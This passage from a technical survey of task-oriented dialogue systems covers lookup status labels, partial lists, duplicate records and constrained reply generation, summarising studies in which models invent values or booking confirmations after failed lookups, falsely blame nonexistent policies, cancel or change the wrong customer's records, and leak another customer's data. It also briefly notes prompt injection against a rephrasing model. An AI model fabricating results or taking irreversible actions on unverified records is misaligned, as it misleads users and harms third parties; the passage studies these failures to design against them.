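The number of matches is enough for SimpleTOD, whose replies contain placeholders, but a model that writes names and prices itself needs the records.

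### What the result should contain

A result for this query could look like this:

```
status:         ok
query:          food = spanish
total_matches:  2
complete_list:  yes
records:        R1  Taberna  cheap     centre
                R2  Espana   moderate  centre
```

The status needs at least three values: "ok", "no_match" and "failed". After "no_match", the system can suggest dropping a condition, and the repeated query shows which conditions there were. After "failed", the number of matching records is unknown, so the system can only report the failure and try again. Programmers often catch a timeout and return an empty list, which makes a failed search look like one with no matches.

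The total saves the model from counting. The "complete_list" field matters when a search matches 33 restaurants and the program sends ten.

Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a page of developer documentation, distinguishes tool errors from protocol errors. The model receives a tool error as a result marked "isError: true", but it never receives a protocol error. The system must therefore return a failed lookup as a tool error so that the model can report it. A search that runs correctly and finds nothing is not an error, so the designer has to label it separately.

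### Failures with and without a label

Labels make a large difference. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for 688 values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance. They forced the model to call the tool, which never returned a usable value. They counted a reply as dishonest if it stated a value anyway or blamed a policy or limitation that didn't exist.

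| What the tool returned | Status in the result | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0% |
| Timeout | error | 0% |
| Result cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Unreadable characters | ok | 23.3% |
| The word "redacted" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |

The model did worst when something else appeared in place of the value. Across the test's eight kinds of failure, 14.1% of replies were dishonest. That rate fell to 0.87% when the prompt made the model write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. It fell only to between 4.5% and 6.5% when the prompt told the model to check the result but gave it no named way to report failure.

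The 0.87% probably makes the method look better than it is. Every result in the test was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have had a perfect score, though it would be useless in a restaurant system. It is safer to have ordinary code set the status, by checking whether the requested field is present and has the right type and returning an error if either check fails. Sethi and colleagues expect this to work but leave it to future research.

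### Six small models and a failing database

Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues tested status labels on task-oriented dialogue itself, in the study whose models invented venues after failed lookups. The six models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each dataset, the experiment used 400 opening requests, of which 100 got a valid result, 100 an empty one, 100 a result from the wrong domain and 100 an API error, such as a timeout. Each model answered under three prompts:

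- no special instruction
- a simple warning not to invent anything and to admit failures
- a procedure keyed to the database status, with a separate instruction for each kind of failure and a ban on made-up names, booking references and confirmations

The table shows how often an automatic detector found an invented result, averaged over the six models.

| Lookup result | MultiWOZ: none | Warning | Status-keyed | SGD: none | Warning | Status-keyed |
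|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 34.3% | 28% | 26.3% | 23.0% | 13% | 18.0% |
| Wrong domain | 47.8% | 30% | 20.8% | 31.0% | 23% | 17.0% |
| API error | 39.7% | 25% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 20% | 14.0% |
| Valid | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reported average | 30.5% | 20.6% | 15.3% | 20.9% | 14.0% | 12.2% |
| Average over failures only | 41% | 28% | 20% | 28% | 19% | 16% |

Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues describe the reported averages as rates on failure turns, but the averages must also include the valid results, on which the detector never flagged anything. The three MultiWOZ rates without an instruction add up to 121.8. Dividing by three gives 40.6%, and dividing by four gives the reported 30.5%. The last row leaves out the valid results. The relative improvement stays the same, about half on MultiWOZ and two fifths on SGD, but the rate at which a model invents something after a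 failed lookup is a third higher than the reported averages.

The status-keyed procedure helped most with API errors. It did little for empty results, the most ordinary of the three failures. On SGD, the simple warning worked better than the procedure for empty results.

The detector may explain some of this, because it relies on text patterns and can flag harmless wording or miss an invention in unusual wording. Nine people also rated 60 replies to failed lookups, looking for claims of a booking or a specific result that the database hadn't returned. The published percentages work out to such claims in 4 of 21 replies without an instruction, 2 of 19 with the warning and none of 20 with the status-keyed procedure. If a fifth of all replies under that procedure contained one, a sample of 20 would include none only about 1% of the time. The raters also found none in the replies to empty results,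 where the detector flagged many. The detector probably overcounts, or catches milder faults than the raters were looking for, so its ranking of the prompts is more trustworthy than its rates.

One model, Phi-3, did worse under the status-keyed procedure than under the warning. On MultiWOZ, its reported rate was 35.2% with the procedure and 31.0% with the warning. On SGD, it was 37.0% with the procedure, 25.2% with the warning, and 32.2% with no instruction. Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues conclude that Phi-3 doesn't reliably follow structured instructions. DeepSeek-R1's rate, by contrast, fell from 37.8% to 5.8% on MultiWOZ.

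The program has the status before the model writes anything, so it can show the model only the instruction for that status, or send a prepared apology without calling the model. Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues report that the prompt also told the model what to do if the status was "wrong_domain", but a program that can set that status can also discard the result and search again.

These small models invented results after clearly reported API errors, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. Size is one likely reason. The requests also differed in whether a model could have learned the answer in training, which is possible for real Cambridge restaurants but not for a fictional account balance. A team using a small model should assume that labels reduce invented results but don't eliminate them.

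### Lists that stop early

A partial list is harder to handle than an error because it looks like a complete result. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents multi-step tasks with files, databases and web services, and made one tool fail in each run. When the tool returned part of the data with no sign that the rest was missing, 38.3% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. When it refused access, 15.3% did. In one run, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it added up only the half of the rows it had received.

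To check that the content of the result was responsible for fabricated answers, Kaynar and colleagues changed only that content. Fabricated answers appeared in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with a plain statement that the data was unavailable. With 324 runs per condition, the gap between the last two could be chance, but the effect of partial data is clear.

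An instruction never to fabricate a value lowered the rate for most explicit errors, but with partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%. Nothing in the partial results pointed to a problem, so the agents weren't hiding one. Similarly, if a search for Spanish restaurants returned only the first ten of a larger number of matches, the model would say that there are ten, and every record it had seen would support the claim. Including the total number of matches would at least give the model something to compare the list with, although the experiment didn't test that.

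Models may also fail to ask for the rest of a list when they can. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) examined the logs of a program that connects coding agents to outside services. No agent had ever requested the next page after an incomplete result, though this didn't hold in two other collections of logs. In a separate test of five models, putting the right file at the top of the list more often changed accuracy by less than three percentage points. Accuracy depended on whether the file was in the list at all. If restaurant searches behave like file searches, filtering out records that don't fit should matter more than ordering the rest.

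### Two reservations under one name

A missing record does more harm when the system is about to change something. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied requests such as "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations have that name. The agent could search, open a record by its number, and carry out one irreversible action. The right response was to ask which reservation the user meant. Each agent ran each of the 16 requests five times per type of lookup.

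The tests covered 36 earlier agents and three newer ones: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra. The table gives the share of runs in which each agent acted.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Three newer agents |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
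| The first of two, with the limit stated in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| The first of two, with the total | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

Showing the earlier agents a total did much less to stop them from cancelling than showing them a list. Most of them gave the right number when asked how many reservations matched, yet most of those still cancelled the one in view in at least a quarter of runs. They cancelled in 8% of the runs in which they had opened the other record and 74% of the runs in which they hadn't. Careful agents may be more likely to look, so this comparison doesn't prove that looking made them stop. The difference between a total and a list is better evidence, because the experimenters decided which one each agent got.

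Whenever the search gave a total, the newer agents opened the other reservation and then never acted. A total is therefore enough for them, but a system built on a smaller or older model should list the records. When there was no sign of another record, the newer agents cancelled almost as often as when there was only one. The lookup is mostly to blame for this, because it had the same description as the tool that returned every match.

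A total is more likely to stop an agent when it contradicts something the user has said about the record itself. In another set of tasks, the user asked the agent to delete a folder and said it was empty, when it contained one file. Agents that normally carried out such requests deleted the folder in 28% of runs if they saw the number of files and 29% if they saw the file listed, compared with 67% and 69% when the user said nothing about the folder's contents. But for reservations, agents that reliably acted when one record matched also acted after seeing a total in 65% of runs, rising to 78% when the user wrongly added "There is only one."

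### Why a better prompt can't reveal a hidden record

Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound on what any agent can do behind such a lookup. Let a₁ be the probability that the agent acts before asking a question when one record fits, and a₂ the same probability when two fit. Then

|a₁ − a₂| ≤ d

where d measures how differently the two situations look to the agent. Formally, it is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two situations give to any set of possible transcripts.

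If the lookup returns the same thing in both situations, d is 0 and a₁ equals a₂, because the agent chooses each step from the transcript so far. Both transcripts start with the same request, so the agent's first search has the same probabilities in both. The search returns the same result, so the next step has the same probabilities too, and so on until the agent acts or asks.

Suppose instead that the lookup reveals the other record in one run out of ten and is otherwise identical. Then d is at most 0.1, and an agent that acts in 95% of cases with one record must act in at least 85% of cases with two.

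The same reasoning applies to safeguards that read the transcript, such as an extra line in the prompt or a second model that approves each action. If the safeguard lowers the probability of acting by r₁ with one record and r₂ with two, then

|r₁ − r₂| ≤ d + d′

where d′ is the distance with the safeguard in place. When both distances are 0, the safeguard stops exactly as many correct cancellations as doubtful ones.

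The experiments are consistent with this. One line in the prompt told agents to ask if a description fitted more than one record. When the search gave the total number of matches, this line reduced how often the earlier agents acted from 54% to 9%. When the search returned the first match without showing whether there were others, the line also made many agents more cautious, but every agent acted about as often with two matching records as with one, within nine percentage points. For 16 of the 36 agents, the line discouraged action in general, and they acted in at most a quarter of runs even when the search listed the only matching record.

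The bound applies only before the agent's first question. An agent can ask "Are you sure there's only one?", but it would have to ask every user, including the great majority for whom the answer is obvious. Unless it asks everyone, the lookup has to return new information.

### A customer with the same name and postcode

τ-bench, the benchmark with simulated retail and airline services, contains a lookup of this kind. Its retail agent can find a customer by name and zip code, and the tool returns the first match. None of the benchmark's 500 customers share both, so the flaw never affects the published scores.

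Zhao and colleagues added a second customer to each of 87 retail tasks, with the same name and zip code as the customer asking for help. They ran 13 agents on these tasks, including 12 of the earlier 36 agents. A language model played the customer asking for help, and in the runs described below it could give its street address if the agent asked.

| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
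|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with no other customer | – | – | 66.0% |
| First match, other customer stored first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| First match, other customer stored last | 0% | 0% | 65.0% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with the street partly masked | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Street check | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

With the original lookup, whether the agent got the right account depended on which customer came first in the database. When the wrong customer came first, agents changed that customer's records or used their payment method in about a quarter of conversations, usually without questioning whether they had the right account. In runs where the simulated customer had no street address to give, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol did so in 18 of 80 conversations. Both models always open another record when a search gives the total number of matches, but this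 lookup doesn't give one.

Returning every match is the simplest repair. It cut wrong-account changes to about 4%, but agents often read both profiles to tell the customers apart and then repeated details from the wrong one. Some of the remaining errors arose because the simulated customer had no email address in the runs without a street address, and often picked one when an agent listed the possible ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol changed no wrong accounts with the full list, but they completed only 11 of 80 tasks, mostly because they insisted on an email address that the customer didn't have.

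When part of the address was masked, the agents leaked customer information through their questions instead. They asked customers to choose between "7** Park Avenue" and "2** Elm Street", which revealed the other customer's street in 64% of the conversations where this could be measured.

The street check is a different repair to the lookup, in which the tool returns only an error when two customers match. The error indicates that there are two matches and that a street address is required. The agent asks for the address, and the tool compares it with the stored addresses. It returns an account only if exactly one matches. The model never receives the other customer's data, so it can't reveal or change that data.

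The two zeros in the last row follow from that design, provided the customer tells the truth, so the experiment's main finding is that the check didn't measurably reduce the number of completed tasks. The experiment didn't test customers who lie about their address or don't know it, and an address is weak proof of identity because other people know it too. Zhao and colleagues therefore say that a real service still needs authentication. They also didn't test giving the model the full list with an instruction to ask for the street. That might prevent nearly as many wrong-account changes, but it would still give the model both customers' data.

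A restaurant search returns less sensitive data, so if Taberna had two branches, the lookup could safely return both, and the system could ask which one the user wanted. The check on the server makes more sense for bookings, orders and accounts, where a record belongs to a particular person.

### How many tools hide records

Lookups that return only the first of several matches seem rare. Zhao and colleagues had language models classify the source code of 418 lookup tools and found four clear cases, two of them in τ-bench and its successor. They chose the tools by hand, so the share among all lookup tools could differ.

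Unmarked partial lists are much more common. Among tools for real services, 85 of the 211 that limit the number of results gave no sign that more might exist. Nearly all of those 85 return at least ten records, so two customers with the same name would both appear. But the model could still give a wrong count or say that nothing else is available. The 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol that Zhao and colleagues checked has no standard field to mark a tool's result as partial.

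In 73 of the 85 tools, the underlying service reported that more records existed, but the code connecting it to the model dropped this information. For example, the payment company Stripe returns a field called "has_more" with its customer lists, and the tool built on it leaves the field out. A developer can fix such a tool by passing on a value the program already has.

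## Generating replies that contain only retrieved values

A model with Taberna's record in its prompt can still write that the restaurant is moderately priced. Limiting how the model may word the reply can prevent many such errors. The table compares five methods for doing this, on the assumption that the lookup returned the right records, code chooses among the fixed templates, and the templates and rules contain no mistakes.

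| Error | Fixed templates | Reworded templates | Placeholders | Prefix tree of records | Grammar for one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented record | Excluded | Possible | Excluded inside placeholders | Less likely | Excluded |
| Real value, wrong record | Excluded | Possible | Excluded if one record fills them all | Less likely | Excluded |
| Wrong count | Excluded | Possible | Possible | Possible | Excluded |
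| False "nothing found" | Excluded | Possible | Possible | Possible | Excluded |
| False confirmation | Excluded | Possible | Possible | Possible | Excluded |
| Answer to another request | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

All five methods can also produce a wrong count or a false "nothing found" if the query was wrong. The grammar allows many more wordings than a fixed template but prevents the same errors, because it restricts the whole reply, not just the values in it.

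### Fixed templates

With fixed templates, a person writes every sentence in advance and code inserts the values:

```
{name} is a {price} {food} restaurant in the {area}.
```

If code fills in all four values from R1, the reply can only be "Taberna is a cheap Spanish restaurant in the centre." Code can also choose the template based on the lookup's status, so that the system reports "nothing found" only when the search ran and matched no record.

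A system with hundreds of templates may need a model to choose among them. Parlant's *Canned Responses*, the documentation of a framework for customer-service agents, describes how this works:

1. The model drafts a reply in its own words.
2. The program finds the templates most similar to the draft.
3. It fills in their fields, using values from tool results where the templates call for them.
4. The model picks the template that best matches its draft.

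In the framework's strict mode, the user never sees the draft, so an invented restaurant in it does no harm. If no template fits, the system sends a prepared message instead.

The program also discards any template with a field that it can't fill. For example, it can't send "Your booking reference is {reference}" unless a booking tool has returned a reference. This prevents false confirmations, but only if every template that confirms a booking has such a field.

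One example in the documentation lacks this protection. A customer asks whether an item is in stock, and the agent picks the template "Yep, we have it. Should I add it to your cart?" The template has no field, so the program doesn't stop the model from choosing it when the item has sold out. A safer version would include a field that the stock tool supplies only when the item is available.

Parlant also offers "generative" fields, which the model fills in itself. In one example, the reply template asks why the customer wants to return an item, and the model supplies the item's name. This is fairly safe for something the customer has just mentioned, but a generative field for a price would again let the model state a value that wasn't retrieved.

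### Templates reworded by a model

Fixed templates sound stiff, especially when the system sends the same one twice in a row. Rasa sends templates by default, but CALM can optionally reword them with the *Contextual Response Rephraser*. This makes them sound more natural but risks changing their meaning. By default, the rephraser uses GPT-5.1 at a low temperature, which reduces this risk by making the wording less varied.

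Even a slight rewording can make a reply false, as when "I can book Taberna" becomes "I've booked Taberna." The rewording prompt also includes the conversation or a summary of it, which leaves the system open to users who tell the model to ignore its instructions. Rasa lets developers turn off rewording for individual replies, which is an obvious choice for confirmations and prices.

Templates are safer to reword before the system goes live, while they still contain placeholders. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) used this method to build test conversations. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote ten paraphrases of each conversation template, a program checked that every message kept its placeholders, and people checked the meaning. A live system could choose at random among paraphrases approved this way. People need to check the meaning because a program that only looks for placeholders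 would accept "I've booked {name}" even if no booking had been made.

### Placeholders

SimpleTOD and SGP-TOD both write delexicalised replies, such as "[name] is a [price] [food] restaurant in the [area]", and code fills in the values.

The values are then as reliable as the record, but the rest of the reply is not. The model can still write "[name] has a lovely terrace", "I couldn't find anything" or "I've booked [name] for you", and the code that fills in names doesn't check these claims. The model can also give a wrong count, such as "three restaurants", unless the count has a placeholder too.

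A placeholder such as [price] doesn't specify which database record its value should come from. This works if only one record can fill it. *DARD* (2024), a system with a separate agent for each domain, gives its agents the number of matches and the details of one matching venue. But a reply that compares Taberna with Espana needs two names and two prices, and the code that fills them in may pair them wrongly.

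### Autoregressive Entity Generation

Huang, Quan and Wang, in *Autoregressive Entity Generation for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog*, tried to keep the values of one record together without placeholders. Their system, ECO, first writes out a complete record and then writes a reply with that record as extra input. A prefix tree constrains the first step. It contains whole records instead of just names:

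```
[name]
├── taberna ── [food] spanish ─── [price] cheap ───── [area] centre
├── espana ─── [food] spanish ─── [price] moderate ── [area] centre
└── beirut ─── [food] lebanese ── [price] cheap ───── [area] centre
```

Once the model has written "taberna", only one path remains in the tree, and that path determines the other values, so the model can't give Taberna the price of Espana.

In one test conversation, the user asked for the phone number, address and postcode of a restaurant called Graffiti. ECO wrote out the restaurant's record, which included the number 01223277977, and copied it into the reply. GPT-KE, an earlier system without this step, gave the right address and postcode but the wrong phone number, 01223323737.

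ECO doesn't query the database during the conversation. Huang and colleagues replaced the values in training conversations with placeholders, then filled these with values from many different records, so the model learned the records during training. A new restaurant would therefore need at least a new branch in the tree, and probably more training.

The evaluation of ECO used MultiWOZ conversations that stayed within one domain. The Inform score measures whether the system offered a place that fits the user's goal, and the Success score measures whether it also gave the details the user asked for. A turn counts as consistent if a single record contains every value that the user and the system mention.

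| System | Inform | Success | Consistent turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model, no record step | 70.9% | 61.4% | 53.0% |
| Record step without the tree | 80.7% | 72.1% | 56.3% |
| Record step with the tree | 83.6% | 75.4% | 56.8% |

Most of the improvement came from writing out a record before the reply. The tree added about three points to Inform and Success but only half a point to consistency, which is within the variation between training runs.

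Some of the 43% of turns counted as inconsistent may contain no false fact. A correct reply that names both Taberna and Espana would count as inconsistent, since no single record contains both names. But the tree guarantees only the intermediate record. The model then writes the reply without any constraint, so it can still miscopy a number or mention a terrace that isn't in the record.

The tree also has no branch for "no match", so a request for Turkish food leads to a restaurant that doesn't serve it. A closed list that lacks "not_in_list" has the same problem.

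### Building a grammar for two Spanish restaurants

In *The Whole Truth and Nothing But the Truth*, Fang, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) describe a program that builds a new grammar for each reply. The grammar is designed to produce only true sentences, and a language model picks the most natural one.

Generating a reply starts with the computation behind it, which includes the request as the system understood it and the result. For example, if the user asks, "Do you have any Spanish restaurants?", the system runs find_restaurants(food = spanish) and gets R1 and R2.

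People write the rules that turn computations into sentences. Each rule has a head, which gives the type of phrase it produces, a body of code that checks whether the rule applies and calculates any further values, and a template. For this search, a rule could look like this:

```
head:      SENTENCE
body:      applies if the computation is find_restaurants(food)
           and the result has two records
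           num = number of records
           a, b = the two records
template:  I found {NUMBER num} {FOOD food} {NOUN}: {PLACE a} and {PLACE b}.
```

The program collects every SENTENCE rule whose body accepts the computation. Each template contains smaller phrases in curly brackets, so the program looks for rules that can express those, such as a PLACE rule for R1. It continues until only words are left. With two more SENTENCE rules for shorter answers, the result could be this grammar:

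```
SENTENCE = "I found" NUMBER "Spanish" NOUN "."
           or "I found" NUMBER "Spanish" NOUN ":" FIRST "and" SECOND "."
           or "Yes."
NUMBER   = "two" or "2"
NOUN     = "restaurant" or "restaurants"
FIRST    = "Taberna" or "Taberna, which is cheap,"
SECOND   = "Espana" or "Espana, which is moderately priced"
```

It allows 21 sentences: four of the first kind, 16 of the second, and "Yes." None mentions Casa Lola, gives the number of restaurants as three, or describes Taberna as moderately priced. Ten contain the mistake "two Spanish restaurant". A stricter rule for plurals could exclude these, but Fang and colleagues usually leave such choices to the language model, which assigns the correct form a much higher probability.

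The model then writes the reply under the same kind of mask that restricts a database query. At each step, the program extends its partial sentences in every way the grammar allows and keeps the five most probable results. This avoids having to list every permitted sentence when a longer answer has thousands of them.

Including the request in the reply also helps the user notice a misunderstanding. In one of the paper's examples, a speech-recognition error leads an assistant to create a meeting with Tara Smith instead of Sarah Smith. A reply that names Tara would reveal the mistake, which a short confirmation would hide. Because the user asked for Sarah, the true reply can be less probable under an unconstrained model, which may well write "Sarah" instead. In the restaurant example, if the tracker loses "Spanish", the rules would produce "I found three restaurants", and the user could notice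 the omission.

### Results with and without the grammar

Fang and colleagues tested the method on questions about calendars, such as whether the user has any meetings tomorrow. They fine-tuned CodeT5-base, a model with 220 million parameters, on 8,938 examples. The model's prompt included the computation and the result, so it always contained the right answer. Three crowd workers rated each of 297 replies per system, and the majority rating counted.

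| Source of the reply | Grammatical | Relevant | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentence from the grammar | 62.3% | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| Model without the grammar | 98.7% | 93.3% | 82.2% |
| Model with the grammar | 99.0% | 96.6% | 91.6% |
| Reference replies from the dataset | 99.0% | 98.0% | 92.3% |

The random sentences were as truthful as the reference replies, but more than a third were ungrammatical. The grammar was therefore enough to keep replies truthful, but the model was needed to make them fluent.

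The reference replies scored only 92.3% because of problems with the test. Fang and colleagues inspected the 23 failures and attributed nine to bad data, eight to crowd workers' mistakes and six to tied votes. So the grammar's 91.6% is close to the highest score possible on the test. When they examined 100 other replies themselves, they found 19 false ones without the grammar and none with it.

Another experiment removed the results from the prompt. Without the grammar, the share of replies that exactly matched the reference fell from 47% to 27%. With the grammar, it fell only from 56% to 54%, because the grammar already contained the values. A model could therefore phrase an answer about an account without the balance in its prompt.

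On MultiWOZ, two of the paper's authors rated 100 replies from each of two systems. All 100 replies generated with the grammar were truthful, compared with 89 of the 100 from MTTOD, a system that writes placeholders. Seven of MTTOD's 11 failures came from mishandled placeholders and four from hallucination. The raters compared the replies with the actions that MTTOD had predicted, not with the database, so a reply that faithfully expressed a wrong action counted as truthful. A perfect score on 100 replies is also compatible with a true error rate of about 3% on that measure.

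### The cost of the rules

Fang and colleagues wrote the calendar system's 187 rules in a matter of hours. That isn't much work for a company, but the rules cover only one kind of request. MultiWOZ needed 14 rules, probably because its action labels already specify what a reply should contain.

The calendar test also favoured the rules. The people who wrote the rules could see both the training and test examples, and they kept only examples whose reference reply the rules could produce. A live system would get questions that no rule covers and would need a fallback.

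A rule can also be wrong. If its body counts the rows of a list that the lookup cut off at ten, every sentence in the grammar will give the same wrong count. Such an error is at least easy to trace and fix, because someone can correct the rule without retraining the model.

The experiment used English, which has few word endings. In a language with more, a restaurant's name or type of food may change form with its position in the sentence. A grammar can list the possible forms for the model to choose from, whereas a simple placeholder inserts the name unchanged.

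### "Looks like it"

A true reply can also be useless. One user asked for any events during the previous March. The calendar had one, "Dancing in Athenny", on 17 March from 4:00 to 4:30 PM. Without the grammar, the model gave the right day but the wrong title, "Erin Go Bragh", and a time one hour too late. The date may have suggested the title, since 17 March is St Patrick's Day and "Erin go bragh" is an Irish slogan. With the grammar, the model answered "Looks like it", without giving the event's title, date or time.

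In the sample of 100, 11 replies generated with the grammar left out information that the reference included, compared with three generated without the grammar. In seven of those 11 cases, the unconstrained model had written something false. The mask blocked the false details, and the model produced a short reply instead of the correct long one.

Part of the cause is probably that the program compares sentences by multiplying the probabilities of all their tokens, which puts long sentences at a disadvantage. If the model gives each token in a 20-token sentence a probability of 90%, the sentence has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so a one-word "Yes." with a probability of 20% would be chosen over it. The model had also learned to use short answers like "Looks like it" from the training data. However, length wasn't a general problem, since 18 of the 100 replies generated with the grammar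 included more correct information than the reference.

Fang and colleagues suggest penalising short replies or weighting the rules. The designer can also remove "Yes." from the grammar when the user wants to choose a restaurant. A system that always answers "Looks like it" after a successful search would never state a false price, so a truthfulness score is informative only alongside a measure of how much the user learned.

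### References to a record and a field

Newer methods mostly avoid writing a grammar for every answer. The model can refer to a stored value by record and field, and code can replace the reference with the value:

```
{{R1.name}} is {{R1.price}}, and {{R2.name}} is {{R2.price}}.
```

Unlike [price], the reference {{R1.price}} has only one possible value. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write references in this form with no special training. The references are ordinary text, so a developer can use any model that follows instructions.

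They tested it on summaries of basketball games, whose statistics have many more fields than a restaurant record. Three of the paper's authors judged whether each reference pointed to the right field, and found that 99.77% did with GPT-3.5 and 99.52% with GPT-4. A program that searched the finished text for matching values and guessed the field was right for only 35% and 46%. Recording the source while writing is much easier than recovering it later, because the same number can appear in several fields.

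The method made the text slightly worse in some tests and better in others. In up to 4% of outputs, at least one reference didn't work, usually leaving the word "undefined" in a sentence. A dialogue system could detect this and have the model regenerate the output.

As with placeholders, the method doesn't check words outside the references. The model can write "{{R1.name}} has a terrace" or type "Taberna is moderately priced". A stricter program could reject any reply with a number or a known restaurant name outside a reference. Values from the user, such as a party size of four or a booking time of 19:00, would then need references to the dialogue state.

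*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) presents a protocol for checking numbers that the model writes itself. The model attaches the identifier of a stored value to each number. The program that displays the reply compares the number with the stored value and marks it as verified only if the two match. The application sets whether a match requires equality or allows rounding, a change of unit such as "K" for thousands, or an approximate value introduced by a word like "about". If the record gives growth as 5.7%, a rule that allows rounding to whole numbers will accept 6%.

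Solatorio proves that no number can receive the mark without matching a stored value, which follows directly from how the program assigns marks. The mark doesn't guarantee that the sentence is about the same thing as the value. In "Espana costs 20 euros", the number would be marked even if its identifier pointed to Taberna's price of 20 euros. Numbers without an identifier still appear, but unmarked. In a restaurant chat, many users probably wouldn't understand what a missing mark meant, so it would be better to withhold replies that contain unmarked numbers.

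### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Recent systems differ in whether they use placeholders. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) presents LUSTER, which does not. Its model receives full database records instead of a summary such as "3 options found" and writes the values directly. Skipping placeholders removes the filling step, reduces the number of parameters to train, and makes it easier to switch to a newer model. It also lets the model use its general knowledge. These advantages are mostly practical, and general knowledge is a likely source of invented menu details. References in curly brackets have some of the same advantages because they need no special tokens.

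Placeholders don't ensure that a reply contains any facts, as a customer-service experiment shows. In *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization*, Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya (2026) replaced details such as names, order numbers and products with placeholders. They altered the activations of six small Llama models to make the replies sound empathetic or formal, then used code to restore the values.

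None of the 1,200 replies contained an unfilled placeholder, but this was almost guaranteed because the code deletes any it can't fill. The replies included only 1.2% to 3.7% of the stored details, depending on the model. With seven or eight details per case, that is about one detail in every six or seven replies. Some details, such as the customer's mood, didn't belong in a reply, but the order number and product often did. The placeholders don't seem to be causing the omissions, because one model's replies included no details in a 100-case test without placeholders.

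### Whether stronger models have narrowed the gap

Nobody seems to have repeated the calendar comparison with a model from 2025 or 2026. The difference of nine percentage points came from a model with 220 million parameters, and a current model would almost certainly copy an event's title and time more reliably.

In a 2024 experiment described in *Dynamic Prompting*, Nehring, Juneja and colleagues put restaurant records and instructions for the current situation into GPT-3.5's prompt and let the model choose the wording. It took the relevant information from the records correctly in 98% of the replies they rated.

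The model repeatedly made two errors. It counted the records listed in the prompt instead of using the total number of matches, which the prompt also gave, and it invented booking references. The published example of a booking prompt instructs the model to assume that the booking succeeded and to provide a reference number, but the prompt doesn't contain one. When Nehring and colleagues added reference numbers in ten test cases, the model stopped inventing them. A template with fields for the total and the reference would have prevented both errors.

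Free wording also had advantages. In one conversation, the language-understanding component missed that the user wanted a restaurant in the city centre, so the prompt listed two restaurants, one of them in the south. GPT-3.5 used the request in the conversation and offered only the central one. A template or grammar based on the faulty query would have presented both. When another user asked for the details by email, the model replied that it couldn't send emails and suggested a screenshot. It also corrected the format of postcodes, which the database stores in lower case without a space.

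Stronger models have probably closed much of the gap when the value is in the prompt, but less of it when the value is missing. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash never invented a value after a clear error message, but it often gave a dishonest reply when the tool returned "redacted" instead of a value. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset for detecting hallucinations in replies based on tool results, creates errors deliberately by having a model change one to three values in a tool's result, so it doesn't show how often current models misquote a value.

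A designer can use different methods for different parts of a conversation. Parlant can switch to strict mode for a single step, such as a payment, and if several settings apply, it uses the strictest. A restaurant system could use fixed templates for confirmations and failed searches, where a wrong word does the most harm, use references for search results, and let the model write freely when asking the user a question.

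## Checking a drafted reply against the records before it is sent

A model that writes its own replies can misstate a record even when the lookup worked, but a program can compare the draft with the records before the user sees the reply. Suppose a user wants a cheap Spanish restaurant and a table at 19:00. The booking call fails, and the model drafts: "There are three Spanish restaurants. Taberna is moderately priced and has a lovely terrace, and I've booked it for 19:00."

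### From a sentence to a query

A checker first splits the draft into claims, each small enough to be true or false by itself. It turns each claim into a query, runs it, and compares the result with the claim. The program then sends the draft, repairs it, replaces it with a fixed template, or hands the conversation to a person.

| Claim | Query | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are three Spanish restaurants | Count records with food = Spanish | 2 | Refuted |
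| Taberna is moderately priced | Price of Taberna | Cheap | Refuted |
| Taberna has a terrace | No such field | – | Not enough information |
| The system booked Taberna for 19:00 | Bookings for this user | None | Refuted |

The three possible verdicts, including "supported", come from *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026). Under that paper's prompt, missing data never counts as a refutation. That is right for the terrace, because the table has no field for terraces. But the missing booking does refute the booking claim, because the system records every booking it makes. Neither claim should reach the user. The program can delete the terrace claim, but it has to replace the booking claim with a statement that the booking failed.

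Some parts of a reply don't need to be checked against the database. *TEA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support agents with tools, uses a model to check each reply for invented facts. The prompt exempts sympathy and generic advice, and allows facts stated by the user as well as those from tool results. A restaurant system needs similar exceptions for pleasantries such as "Happy to help!" and for details the user provides, such as the number of guests.

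A model can write the queries. In *Evergreen* (2026), a model compiles each claim into a query, which then runs on the engine that produced the original answer. *Thucy* (2025) uses several agents to check claims across databases and bases its verdicts on SQL queries and their results, which a person can inspect.

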